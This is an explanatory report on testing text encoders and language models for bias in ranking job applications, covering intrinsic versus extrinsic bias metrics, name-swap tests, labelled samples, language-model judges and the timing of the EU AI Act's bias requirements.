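An encoder that links men with competence does not always rank men's applications higher. Suppose its vectors have three numbers, and the third is higher for men's names than for women's and higher for "skilled" than for "careless". An association test would find a bias. Two applications that differ only in the name have the vectors (4, 3, 1) for a man and (4, 3, −1) for a woman. If the job description has the vector (4, 3, 0), both applications have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it, so they tie. If another job's description has the vector (4, 3, 0.5), the man's application scores 0.995 and the woman's 0.956.

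The association test gives the same result for both posts because it does not use the job descriptions. Researchers call such a score intrinsic because it comes from the model alone. Extrinsic scores measure what the finished system does. An intrinsic score helps the firm choose an encoder only if encoders with higher scores tend to treat groups less equally.

### Static vectors in finished systems

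Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, looked for this link across hundreds of trained models. Their intrinsic score was WEAT, the standard association test for static vectors. The experiments worked as follows:

1. Train vectors on Wikipedia or Twitter posts, using word2vec or fastText.
2. Make versions of the vectors with more bias and with less.
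3. Measure each version with WEAT.
4. Build a system on each version, keeping the vectors fixed while the rest of the system learns its task.
5. Measure how much better the system does for one group than for another, and correlate this gap with the WEAT score.

To reduce the bias, the researchers either removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", before training the vectors, or adjusted finished vectors to move words such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart. Reversing either procedure increased the bias.

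One task, tested on WinoBias, was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. WinoBias sentences pair occupations with stereotyped or unexpected pronouns. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores correlated moderately with a larger performance gap between the two kinds of sentence, but with fastText there was no significant correlation.

The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish. The English results showed no overall link. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system caught) among the adjusted vectors, but a negative one among vectors trained on altered text. In Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation for gender, and the one positive result for bias against migrants was probably noise.

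Even the choice of training method could reverse a gap. With unaltered vectors, the fastText system's precision (the share of tweets flagged as hate speech that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias, and should test the application directly.

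### Matching the words

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) reports that intrinsic and extrinsic scores often measured different biases. One WEAT test compares maths and arts words, while WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary, so a system could link physicians with men without linking algebra with men.

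They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the vectors and took the WEAT word lists directly from the test data. For WinoBias, the lists were its stereotyped occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and a combination of the two.

| Task and word lists | word2vec | fastText |
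|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, lists from the test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Pronouns, standard WEAT lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech by gender, lists from the test data | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech by race, lists from the test data | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

The first two rows differ in the words altered as well as in the measurement. For the first row, Katô and Miyao altered the vectors of occupation and gender words and then ran WEAT on those same words. For the second, they altered the vectors of words for careers, families, maths, science and the arts, which may have barely changed the vectors of most occupations. The experiment therefore shows that deliberately changing how strongly occupations lean towards one gender affects both scores. It is weaker evidence that WEAT can rank unaltered encoders, which probably differ less.

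Unequal treatment also appeared in systems with a WEAT score of zero. They did about 0.1 better on stereotyped sentences than on the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the pronoun test with WEAT.

They suggest that hate speech behaves differently because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The system has to process the whole tweet, while WEAT tests individual words. A pronoun system's task is closer to WEAT because it matches "she" to an occupation. There may still be a weak link for hate speech. If a system associates one group with hateful words, it should catch more of the hateful tweets for that group but also raise more false alarms. All eight correlations of WEAT with precision and recall had the predicted sign, although only one had a p-value below 0.05.

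The firm's cosine ranking resembles the hate-speech task in this respect, because each score depends on a whole application. If the firm runs an association test, it should at least take the attribute words from its own job descriptions.

### Contextual encoders

In 2022 Steed and colleagues coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that biases from a model's original training reappear when someone adapts it to a task. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Steed's study and several others largely found that the hypothesis did not hold for masked-word models after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task).

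Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared the two kinds of score on 19 contextual models. The scores did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched definitions of bias and noisy test data. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a modest correlation. Katô and Miyao add that none of the 19 models had undergone debiasing, so their bias may have varied too little for a correlation to show.

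Some scores predict unequal treatment better than others. Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Tan and Celis's association test, which uses the inserted word's own vector, correlated strongly with the bias of the resulting classifiers, while CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of paired sentences, correlated less strongly. Five models are again too few to rule out chance.

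A strong correlation can also depend on measuring bias and unequal treatment on the same texts. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic score that had correlated strongly with several measures of unequal treatment when both were computed on the same dataset. When the intrinsic score was computed on WinoBias instead, r² was 0.025, a correlation of about 0.16. Part of the original correlation may therefore have come from peculiarities of the shared dataset.

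Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, ran the experiment closest to the firm's case. They put biographies through 22 models and trained a small classifier on the vectors to predict occupations, without changing the models. They also made two versions of each model's vectors with the main gender directions removed, which gave 66 classifiers. For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men that the classifier recognised correctly.

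They then took the classifiers with unusually high or low bias and tested whether they could use an intrinsic score to pick the more biased of two. SAME, their cosine score that ignores the direction of a bias, was right 66 per cent of the time, and WEAT 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. In a separate task, toxic comment detection, SAME was right 58 per cent of the time for gender, 61 per cent for race and 89 per cent for religion. Across all the models, however, the overall scores rarely correlated significantly with the gap in treatment.

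The link was clearer for individual occupations. In most models, when an occupation's biographies lay closer to female words, the classifier tended to recognise women in that occupation more often than men. This held even though Schröder and colleagues had removed names and pronouns. An average over all occupations hides this pattern. For example, a classifier that favours women as nurses and men as surgeons might have the same average gap as one that favours men in both. The firm should therefore compute a separate score for each post it wants to fill.

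### Evidence that bias carries over

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the link between bias before and after adaptation because they measured it differently at each stage. Their own study used one measure for both. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they calculated how much more often a model chose that occupation when the sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. They did this first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four text-generating models they tested.

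This test is less demanding than it may seem, because it used the same model, parameters and sentences both times and changed only the way of asking. The correlation is also across occupations within one model, so it does not show that a less biased model makes fairer decisions.

Bias can fall while the correlation stays high. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, for example, the correlation would still be 1. With a plain multiple-choice prompt, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 per cent in Llama 3 70B, but only from 29.5 to 28.2 per cent in Falcon 40B. A firm could use these results to guess which occupations are at risk, but not how large the effect will be.

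Changing the model and then looking at its decisions gives more direct evidence. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three language models to drop gender stereotypes about money and work. One training question asks who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the options. The bias is

gap = |p(women) − p(men)| / (p(women) + p(men))

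If the model gives "women" a probability of 0.06 and "men" 0.02, the gap is the difference divided by the sum, 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. The training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises the probability of the other and penalises any difference between the two. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original, to preserve its ability to write.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models for three decision tasks built from data on credit, employment and income. In some experiments the model only supplied vectors to a separate classifier, as an encoder would. They report that the training significantly reduced the stereotypes and that decisions became fairer in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. They chose the final classifiers by accuracy alone, so the fairer decisions did not come from picking the fairest classifiers.

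The study is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. But the extra training may have changed more than the stereotypes. For example, it may have made gender harder to read from the vectors. A tester could check for this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on questions unrelated to gender. The results cover only men and women, and only tasks where a classifier had learned from past outcomes.

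### Other causes of a weak correlation

A classifier learns from its own training data as well as from the vectors. In Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's hiring experiment, much of the unequal treatment came from biased past scores. If several firms trained classifiers on the same vectors, those with more biased records would probably treat applicants less equally, even though the encoder's bias score would be the same for all. Ranking by cosine similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from past decisions. More of any unequal treatment must then come from the encoder and the texts, so an intrinsic score may predict it better, but none of these studies tested a cosine ranking.

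Noise also weakens correlations. A score's reliability is the correlation it would have with itself on a fresh set of test items. A standard formula from psychology gives the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both scores have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Association scores that change when "this" becomes "that" in a template, as Delobelle and colleagues found, are likely to suffer from this.

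Noise and mismatched word lists can hide a real link between a bias score and unequal treatment, but they are not evidence that the link exists. The studies suggest that bias in the vectors can affect decisions, and that a general bias score is a poor predictor of the size of that effect.

### Surnames in Chile

Two studies from 2026 tested current text-generating models, most of which are far more capable than the models above. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest membership of the country's elite, and collected 8,256 responses from eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

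To measure association, Abdullah X asked each model to divide 100 points among universities or schools of different status, given only a surname. All eight models gave high-status institutions more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference was significant in seven models, where it ranged from 7 to 62 points. Elite surnames are also rarer, so the study included ten rare surnames with no known link to status. Elite surnames scored significantly higher than these in every model, so rarity alone cannot explain the association.

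The decisions hardly changed when the same candidate appeared with a different surname. Each model scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Abdullah X had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.10 standard deviations as too small to matter. In five models, the results were precise enough to show that the difference between elite and common names was within that limit. In two others, they were too imprecise to tell. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite names by 0.095 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but small.

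Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). The estimate is imprecise because there are so few models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation is also hard to detect when one of the two quantities barely varies. Comparing the two measures within a single model is more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but almost no effect on decisions.

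An encoder might behave differently from the models in this study. Those models received four kinds of relevant evidence about each candidate and, in the main experiment, explicit weights for combining them. A capable model can follow those instructions and ignore the surname. A cosine ranking has no such instructions, and the surname helps to form the application's vector, every part of which enters the score. The study does show that learning an association and using it in decisions are separate, which is also true of the encoder in the three-number example, but it gives no reason to expect the firm's encoder to ignore names.

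### Ten audits that rank models differently

A supplier might publish a bias audit of its finished system instead of an intrinsic score. For *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (September 2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues ran ten such audits of occupational gender bias on the same ten language models. The audits included multiple-choice questions, reference letters, pronoun tests and hiring decisions between equal candidates.

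Guey and colleagues report that eight of the ten audits detected bias. The other two were of little use because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The evidence for detection is weaker than it looks because they averaged the absolute size of each model's score, which cannot be negative. If two unbiased models score 0.04 and −0.04 by chance, for example, the average absolute score is 0.04, which looks like bias. The highest result, 0.57 for a test in which models describe imaginary people, is hard to attribute to chance, but the results of 0.04 and 0.06 from two other audits could be mostly noise.

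To see whether the audits agreed on which models were more biased, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every audit ranks the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings cancel out completely. For m audits and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. If three audits all rank three models in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9. S is then 18, and W is 216/216 = 1. If each audit puts a different model first, second and third, all the totals are 6 and W is 0.

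For the eight usable audits, W was 0.07 (p = 0.83). Random rankings would give about 0.12 on average, so their rankings agreed no better than chance. The calculation used nine models, because one refused to answer the hiring questions. With so few models, this result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

The audits were also short, with 12 to 40 items each, and most were unreliable. The two most reliable had reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.56. By the formula above, even if those two measured exactly the same bias, their observed correlation would be only about 0.57. Under the same assumption, an audit with a reliability of 0.11 would have an expected correlation of only 0.25 with the most reliable one.

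Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to test whether the original models were too similar to rank. Several audits became more reliable, with one rising from 0.39 to 0.71, but their rankings still did not agree. Among the six added models alone, W was 0.11. This suggests that the audits measure different things, although two or three of the six audits in this comparison were still too unreliable for their rankings to agree with any others.

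The direction of the bias also depended on the format. When models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women, but their free writing and pronoun choices tended to follow male stereotypes. In a version of the study that tested social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

Most of these audits cannot run on an encoder, because it produces no answers. The scores and the preference for women therefore do not apply to encoders, and training a chatbot to answer neutrally may affect its decisions in ways that have no counterpart in an encoder. Comparing audits is still a problem for encoders, however. If a supplier reports that its encoder came first in one bias audit, the firm has little reason to think that it would come first in another audit or on the firm's own applications.

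### Swapping names in the firm's own ranking

The firm can measure unequal treatment directly with a swap test. It replaces the name on an application, runs the whole system again and checks whether the interview decision changes. Nobody has to know which applicants deserve an interview, because the two versions have the same qualifications and should get the same result. This is the metamorphic testing described earlier, with a decision as the output.

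Employment researchers have long used the same design, sending employers matched CVs with different names and counting the replies. For the firm's ranking of 500 applications, where the top 50 go to a recruiter, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose at least 20 men's names and 20 women's names, and pair them at random.
2. Take one application and make two copies, one with each name from a pair. Change pronouns and titles to match.
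3. Put the first copy in the pool with the other 499 applications, rank them all and record whether it reaches the top 50. Do the same with the second copy.
4. Restore the original and repeat for every other application, using the pairs equally often.

The firm should not give all 500 applicants men's names, rank them, and then do the same with women's names. Exactly 50 would reach the recruiter both times, so the selection rate would be 10 per cent for both groups no matter how biased the encoder was.

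Suppose the test gives these results:

| | Selected with the woman's name | Not selected with the woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected with the man's name** | 41 | 14 |
| **Not selected with the man's name** | 4 | 441 |

With men's names, the system selects 55 of the 500, or 11 per cent. With women's names, it selects 45, or 9 per cent. The ratio is 9/11 = 0.82. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is grounds for suspicion, so this system passes.

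The pairs show a clearer difference. The name changed the outcome for 18 applications, and the man's name got the better result in 14 of them. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 18 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then have a probability of about 0.03. A test that treated the 55 and the 45 as coming from two separate groups of 500 people would give a p-value of about 0.29 and miss the effect.

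Most applications are too strong or too weak for a name to matter. Among the 59 applications selected with at least one of the names, 18, nearly a third, had outcomes that depended on the name. The paired test also needs enough changed outcomes. With only five, even a 5 to 0 split gives a p-value of 0.06, so a small test with no significant result may have had too few changed outcomes to produce one.

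The coin-toss calculation treats the 18 changes as independent, but they share a limited number of names. If one unusual woman's name caused most of the losses, the result would reflect that name more than women's names in general. The firm should check the result for each pair of names. It should also swap one man's name for another man's, because any edit moves the vector a little and can push an application across the cut-off. If those swaps also change about 18 outcomes, but evenly in both directions, the system is unstable near the cut-off, and the 14 to 4 split is still evidence of bias.

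Including a version with no name is also useful. In the surname study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates lower when any surname was visible, by 2.7 points for elite names and 3.3 for common ones. Comparing only elite with common names would have missed most of this effect.

### Swap tests of hiring systems

Wilson and Caliskan's résumé experiment was a large swap test of cosine rankings, in which white-associated names usually did better. Its percentages are the share of tests that favoured one group, so they don't show how many applicants lost a place. A firm needs that number to judge the harm, and has to get it from its own applications and cut-off.

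A newer test had a different result. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used an encoder fine-tuned for the purpose to rank CVs by cosine similarity. Language models wrote CVs for 100 imaginary candidates and made versions that signalled gender, age, place of residence, language or disability. The test included unsuitable candidates so that it could detect an unqualified person moving up the ranking as well as a qualified one moving down.

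For every version, the changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the limits the researchers had set. Two of their nine measures gave borderline results, one of how far candidates moved in the ranking and one of how well the ranking put suitable candidates near the top. One of these results came from the neutral CVs, which did not signal any group, so it cannot be evidence of bias.

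Yashwant and colleagues did not include race among their five characteristics, so the two studies do not contradict each other on it. They also used a different encoder and far fewer CVs, and 100 candidates may be too few to reveal a small effect on the shortlist. They used language models to write the CV versions, and they acknowledge that the model may change how qualified a candidate seems along with the intended signal. Replacing a name with a simple search-and-replace program avoids this risk. Their report format has two sets of pass marks, a strict one for research and a looser one for executives and lawyers, so a buyer told that a system passed needs to know which set applied.

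The average absolute change in rank measures how unstable the ranking is, but only the average signed change shows whether one group tends to lose places. If changing the name moves one applicant up 10 places and another down 10, the average absolute change is 10 places and the average signed change is zero.

The same test works for other kinds of search. If clients search the firm's staff directory for "experienced tax adviser", a tester can change the name on a profile and record where the profile ranks. A fall from third to ninth matters even if the page shows ten results, because people look more closely at the first few. In the contract archive, the tester could swap the names of two customers to see whether a clause about damaged goods ranks lower when it mentions an unfamiliar company.

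### What a name does not isolate

A name swap shows that the name caused a change in the result, but not which property of the name was responsible. Abdullah X notes that names rarely signal just one thing and can mix ancestry or class with other cultural cues. Names also differ in the typical age of the people who have them, how common they are, and how many pieces the encoder splits them into. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" may change all of these at once.

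Suppose the firm tests four groups of names and finds these selection rates:

| | Common names (%) | Rare names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Black-associated | 10.8 | 9.2 |

A tester who compared common white-associated names with rare Black-associated ones would report a gap of 1.8 percentage points and call it racial bias. The gap within each column is only 0.2 points, so most of the difference comes from how common the names are. The rare surnames in the Chilean study served the same purpose.

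The right fix depends on the cause. If a firm finds a penalty for rare names, it can remove all names before encoding the applications. Trying to remove race from the vectors would help little.

Removing the names would make the system pass any test that swaps only names, even if it still treated men and women differently because of other clues. The firm can also test some of these clues, for instance by changing "captain of the women's rowing team" to "captain of the men's rowing team", or by adding or removing a career break. Results for a career break are harder to interpret, because a break may also change the applicant's experience, and the two versions may then deserve different scores.

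## Using a small labelled sample before release

A swap test can show that an applicant is denied an interview because of their name, but not whether the applicants who get interviews are the right ones. To find that out, someone has to read and judge at least some of the applications. The firm needs these judgments as labels to learn how often the system is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for one group than another.

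### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose the firm's 500 applicants are half men and half women, and the system selects 25 of each. Recruiters then read all the applications without names and decide who is suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 250 | 250 |
| Selected | 25 | 25 |
| Suitable | 40 | 40 |
| Suitable and selected | 20 | 10 |
| Suitable but rejected | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) |

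The system selects 10 per cent of both men and women, but it rejects half of the suitable men and three-quarters of the suitable women. It also selects 15 unsuitable women and 5 unsuitable men.

The firm can check for equal selection rates, which researchers call demographic or statistical parity, using its decisions and each applicant's group. To check for equal error rates, it also needs to know whether each applicant was suitable. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes several versions of equal error rates. One compares the share of suitable people selected from each group, another compares the share of unsuitable people selected, and a stricter one requires both shares to be equal across groups.

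A useful system usually cannot meet both standards if the share of suitable people differs between groups. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another are suitable, and the system selects 80 per cent of the suitable people and 5 per cent of the unsuitable people in each. It then selects 27.5 per cent of the first group and 12.5 per cent of the second. The firm has to choose between the standards, partly based on how much it trusts its labels.

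Biased labels can make an unfair system look fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with a program that marks out regions in photographs of faces. The researchers corrupted the labels for one group. When they raised the corruption from 50 to 75 per cent, the performance gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Using past hiring decisions as labels could mislead the firm in the same way. New judgements from two recruiters who work separately and see neither names nor the system's ranking would be better, although the recruiters may still share a prejudice.

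### How many labels

A small labelled sample is often enough to estimate the overall success rate. If a lawyer tries 100 searches and the right clause appears near the top in 90 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 84 to 96 per cent.

Comparing groups takes many more labels. To distinguish an error rate p₁ in one group from p₂ in another, the number of labelled cases needed per group is approximately

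n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. For error rates of 10 and 15 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

so the firm needs about 1,360 labels altogether. Telling 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent would take about 2,500 per group.

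The required sample sizes include only cases in which the error could have occurred. Only suitable applicants can be wrongly rejected, and in the example they make up 16 per cent of each group, so the recruiters would have to read about 4,250 applications per group to find 680 suitable people. Even if they labelled all 500 applications, the firm could reliably detect a difference in overall error rates only if it were at least as large as 10 versus 19 per cent.

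*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that comparing even selection rates precisely requires many cases per group. It proposes that auditors of the same language model pool their results by exchanging only summary statistics. Employers that use the same ranking system could similarly pool their error counts, provided they agree on what "suitable" means.

The firm should choose the applications to label at random, and include those the system rejected. If recruiters label only the people they interview, they will miss every suitable applicant the system turned down. The firm can label more of the applications near the cut-off, where mistakes are likely, but must then give each one less weight. An application with a one in two chance of being labelled should count twice, and one with a one in ten chance should count ten times.

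### Correcting a model's labels

A language model could judge thousands of applications cheaply, but its raw count of errors would probably be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. This judge would overestimate the accuracy of a system that is right half the time, putting it at 60 per cent, and underestimate the accuracy of one that is right 90 per cent of the time, putting it at 84 per cent.

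Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such labels without trusting them. A model labels every case, people label a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the model's overall average:

corrected rate = model's rate on all cases − (model's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the firm has 10,000 past applications, and a language model judges that the system made an error in 12 per cent of them. On a separate sample of 400, the model finds errors in 11 per cent and people find them in 14 per cent. The corrected rate is

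12 − (11 − 14) = 15 per cent

The model missed three percentage points of errors on the sample, so the method assumes that it missed about as many elsewhere.

The 95 per cent confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

1.96 √(variance of (model − people)/n + variance of model/N)

where n is the size of the human-labelled sample and N the number of other cases. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 20 of the 400. The margin is then 2.3 percentage points. The human labels alone would give 14 per cent with a margin of 3.4 points, and it would take about 900 of them to reduce that margin to 2.3.

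How much the method helps depends on the quality of the model. If the model disagreed with people on 60 of the 400 cases, the margin would be 3.8 points, which is wider than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model's labels, so the result is essentially never worse than using only the human labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof that the method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the true ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.78, so 400 human labels can be as informative as about 1,000 at most. If ρ were 0.5, the maximum would be 533.

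The method allows the model to be inaccurate or biased, but it assumes that the sample represents the other cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's predictions must also not depend on the data under analysis. If the firm adjusts the model's instructions until the model agrees with the 400 human labels, the firm therefore needs a new sample for the correction.

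To compare groups, the firm must correct each group separately. The following figures are consistent with the example:

| | Model, all cases (%) | Model, sample (%) | People, sample (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Women | 12 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| Both | 12 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

The model finds the same error rate for men and women because it misses more of the errors that affect women. Adding three points to both groups would give 15 per cent for each and hide the gap. With 200 human labels per group, the corrected gap is 4 points with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it could still be due to chance. Human labels alone would give a margin of 6.8 points.

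### Language models as judges of fairness

Several recent studies found that language models judge bias much as people do. In *AccessEval* (2025), three models scored answers for disability bias, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 with human ratings. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with two human annotators on 150 responses and found that the model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes on a five-point scale. Their average rating was only 0.11 points below the human panel's, though Google's models were more lenient and most of OpenAI's were harsher.

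These studies dealt with statements and model-written answers, which is a different task from deciding whether a ranking system wrongly rejected an accountant. A model can also agree well with human raters on average but disagree often with some of them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual human raters. On two datasets the model's error rate did not differ between groups of raters, but on a third it disagreed with Black raters 38 per cent of the time and with raters from other ethnic groups 23 to 30 per cent of the time.

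Spelling can affect the verdict too. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses. They asked four models whether each response supported a stereotype-related answer about one of two people or neither. At a realistic level of noise, the least stable model changed up to 12.3 per cent of its decisions, and the most stable up to 1.8 per cent. Changes from "neither" to one of the people outnumbered the reverse by as much as 120 to 1. The researchers did not test whether the decisions were correct, and they did not use job applications. Still, the firm should check whether its judge treats an application differently after someone corrects the spelling, because applicants writing in a second language may make more mistakes.

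A more serious problem arises when the judge shares the encoder's bias. Suppose there are 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women, and the encoder undervalues applicants with career breaks, most of whom are women. It rejects 15 of the men and 30 of the women. Because the judge has the same bias, it labels 3 of the rejected men and 20 of the rejected women unsuitable and counts their rejections as correct.

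| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants rejected, true rate | 15 of 100 (15%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Suitable applicants rejected, according to the judge | 12 of 97 (12.4%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

The judge finds almost no difference between the groups, although the true rate for women is twice as high.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When used as judges, models tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same provider.

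Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusually harsh one makes both models look too generous. The study did not include encoders, but many encoders start from language models of the same families, so similar correlations are likely. The firm should at least avoid a judge from the same family as its encoder.

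Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula for averaging, ten equally good judges with that correlation are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

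Human labels can correct even an error that every judge makes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sends a case to a person more often when the human answer is hard to predict, but gives every case some chance of a human check. It weights the results to account for these unequal chances and lets the user stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Its guarantee does not require the judges to be unbiased or independent. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative.

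This guarantee covers the average human label across the whole population. A firm that wants error rates for women over 50 needs enough human-labelled examples from that group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) similarly warns that a method for calibrating judges may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. If the human labellers also undervalue career breaks, the correction will reproduce their prejudice.

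### Estimating who belongs to which group

The firm needs to know applicants' groups to calculate selection rates or error rates by group. Asking applicants is the most direct way, but some will not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. A statistics office can sometimes supply totals for an area or a category of people, as one did in the Dutch student grant audit. Otherwise, the firm may try to estimate group membership from names and addresses.

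One common method combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 1 in 1,000 members of group A and 3 in 1,000 members of group B. The probability that the applicant belongs to group A is

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.33

Adding the address lowers the estimate from 60 to 33 per cent. The calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group. This assumption can fail, for instance if a family with a rare surname has lived in one district for generations. Names also change through marriage or adoption, and figures from an old census may not describe recent migrants.

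Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 12 per cent for group A and 8 per cent for group B, the groups are equally large, and the firm guesses each person's group correctly 80 per cent of the time. Its estimates will be

A: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2 per cent

B: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8 per cent

The measured gap is 2.4 points instead of 4. But mistakes related to the outcome can also exaggerate a gap. If the system penalises distinctive names, and the firm recognises only the members of group B who have them, the firm will count the worst-treated members as group B and the others as group A. A swap test avoids this problem because the tester chooses the names, but it measures the effect of the name, not how the system treats everyone in the group.

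### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require checks for bias in recruitment systems, but this requirement has not yet taken effect. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article does not set a maximum difference between groups or prescribe a particular test.

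The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the category that includes recruitment. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date and adds that most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still being developed.

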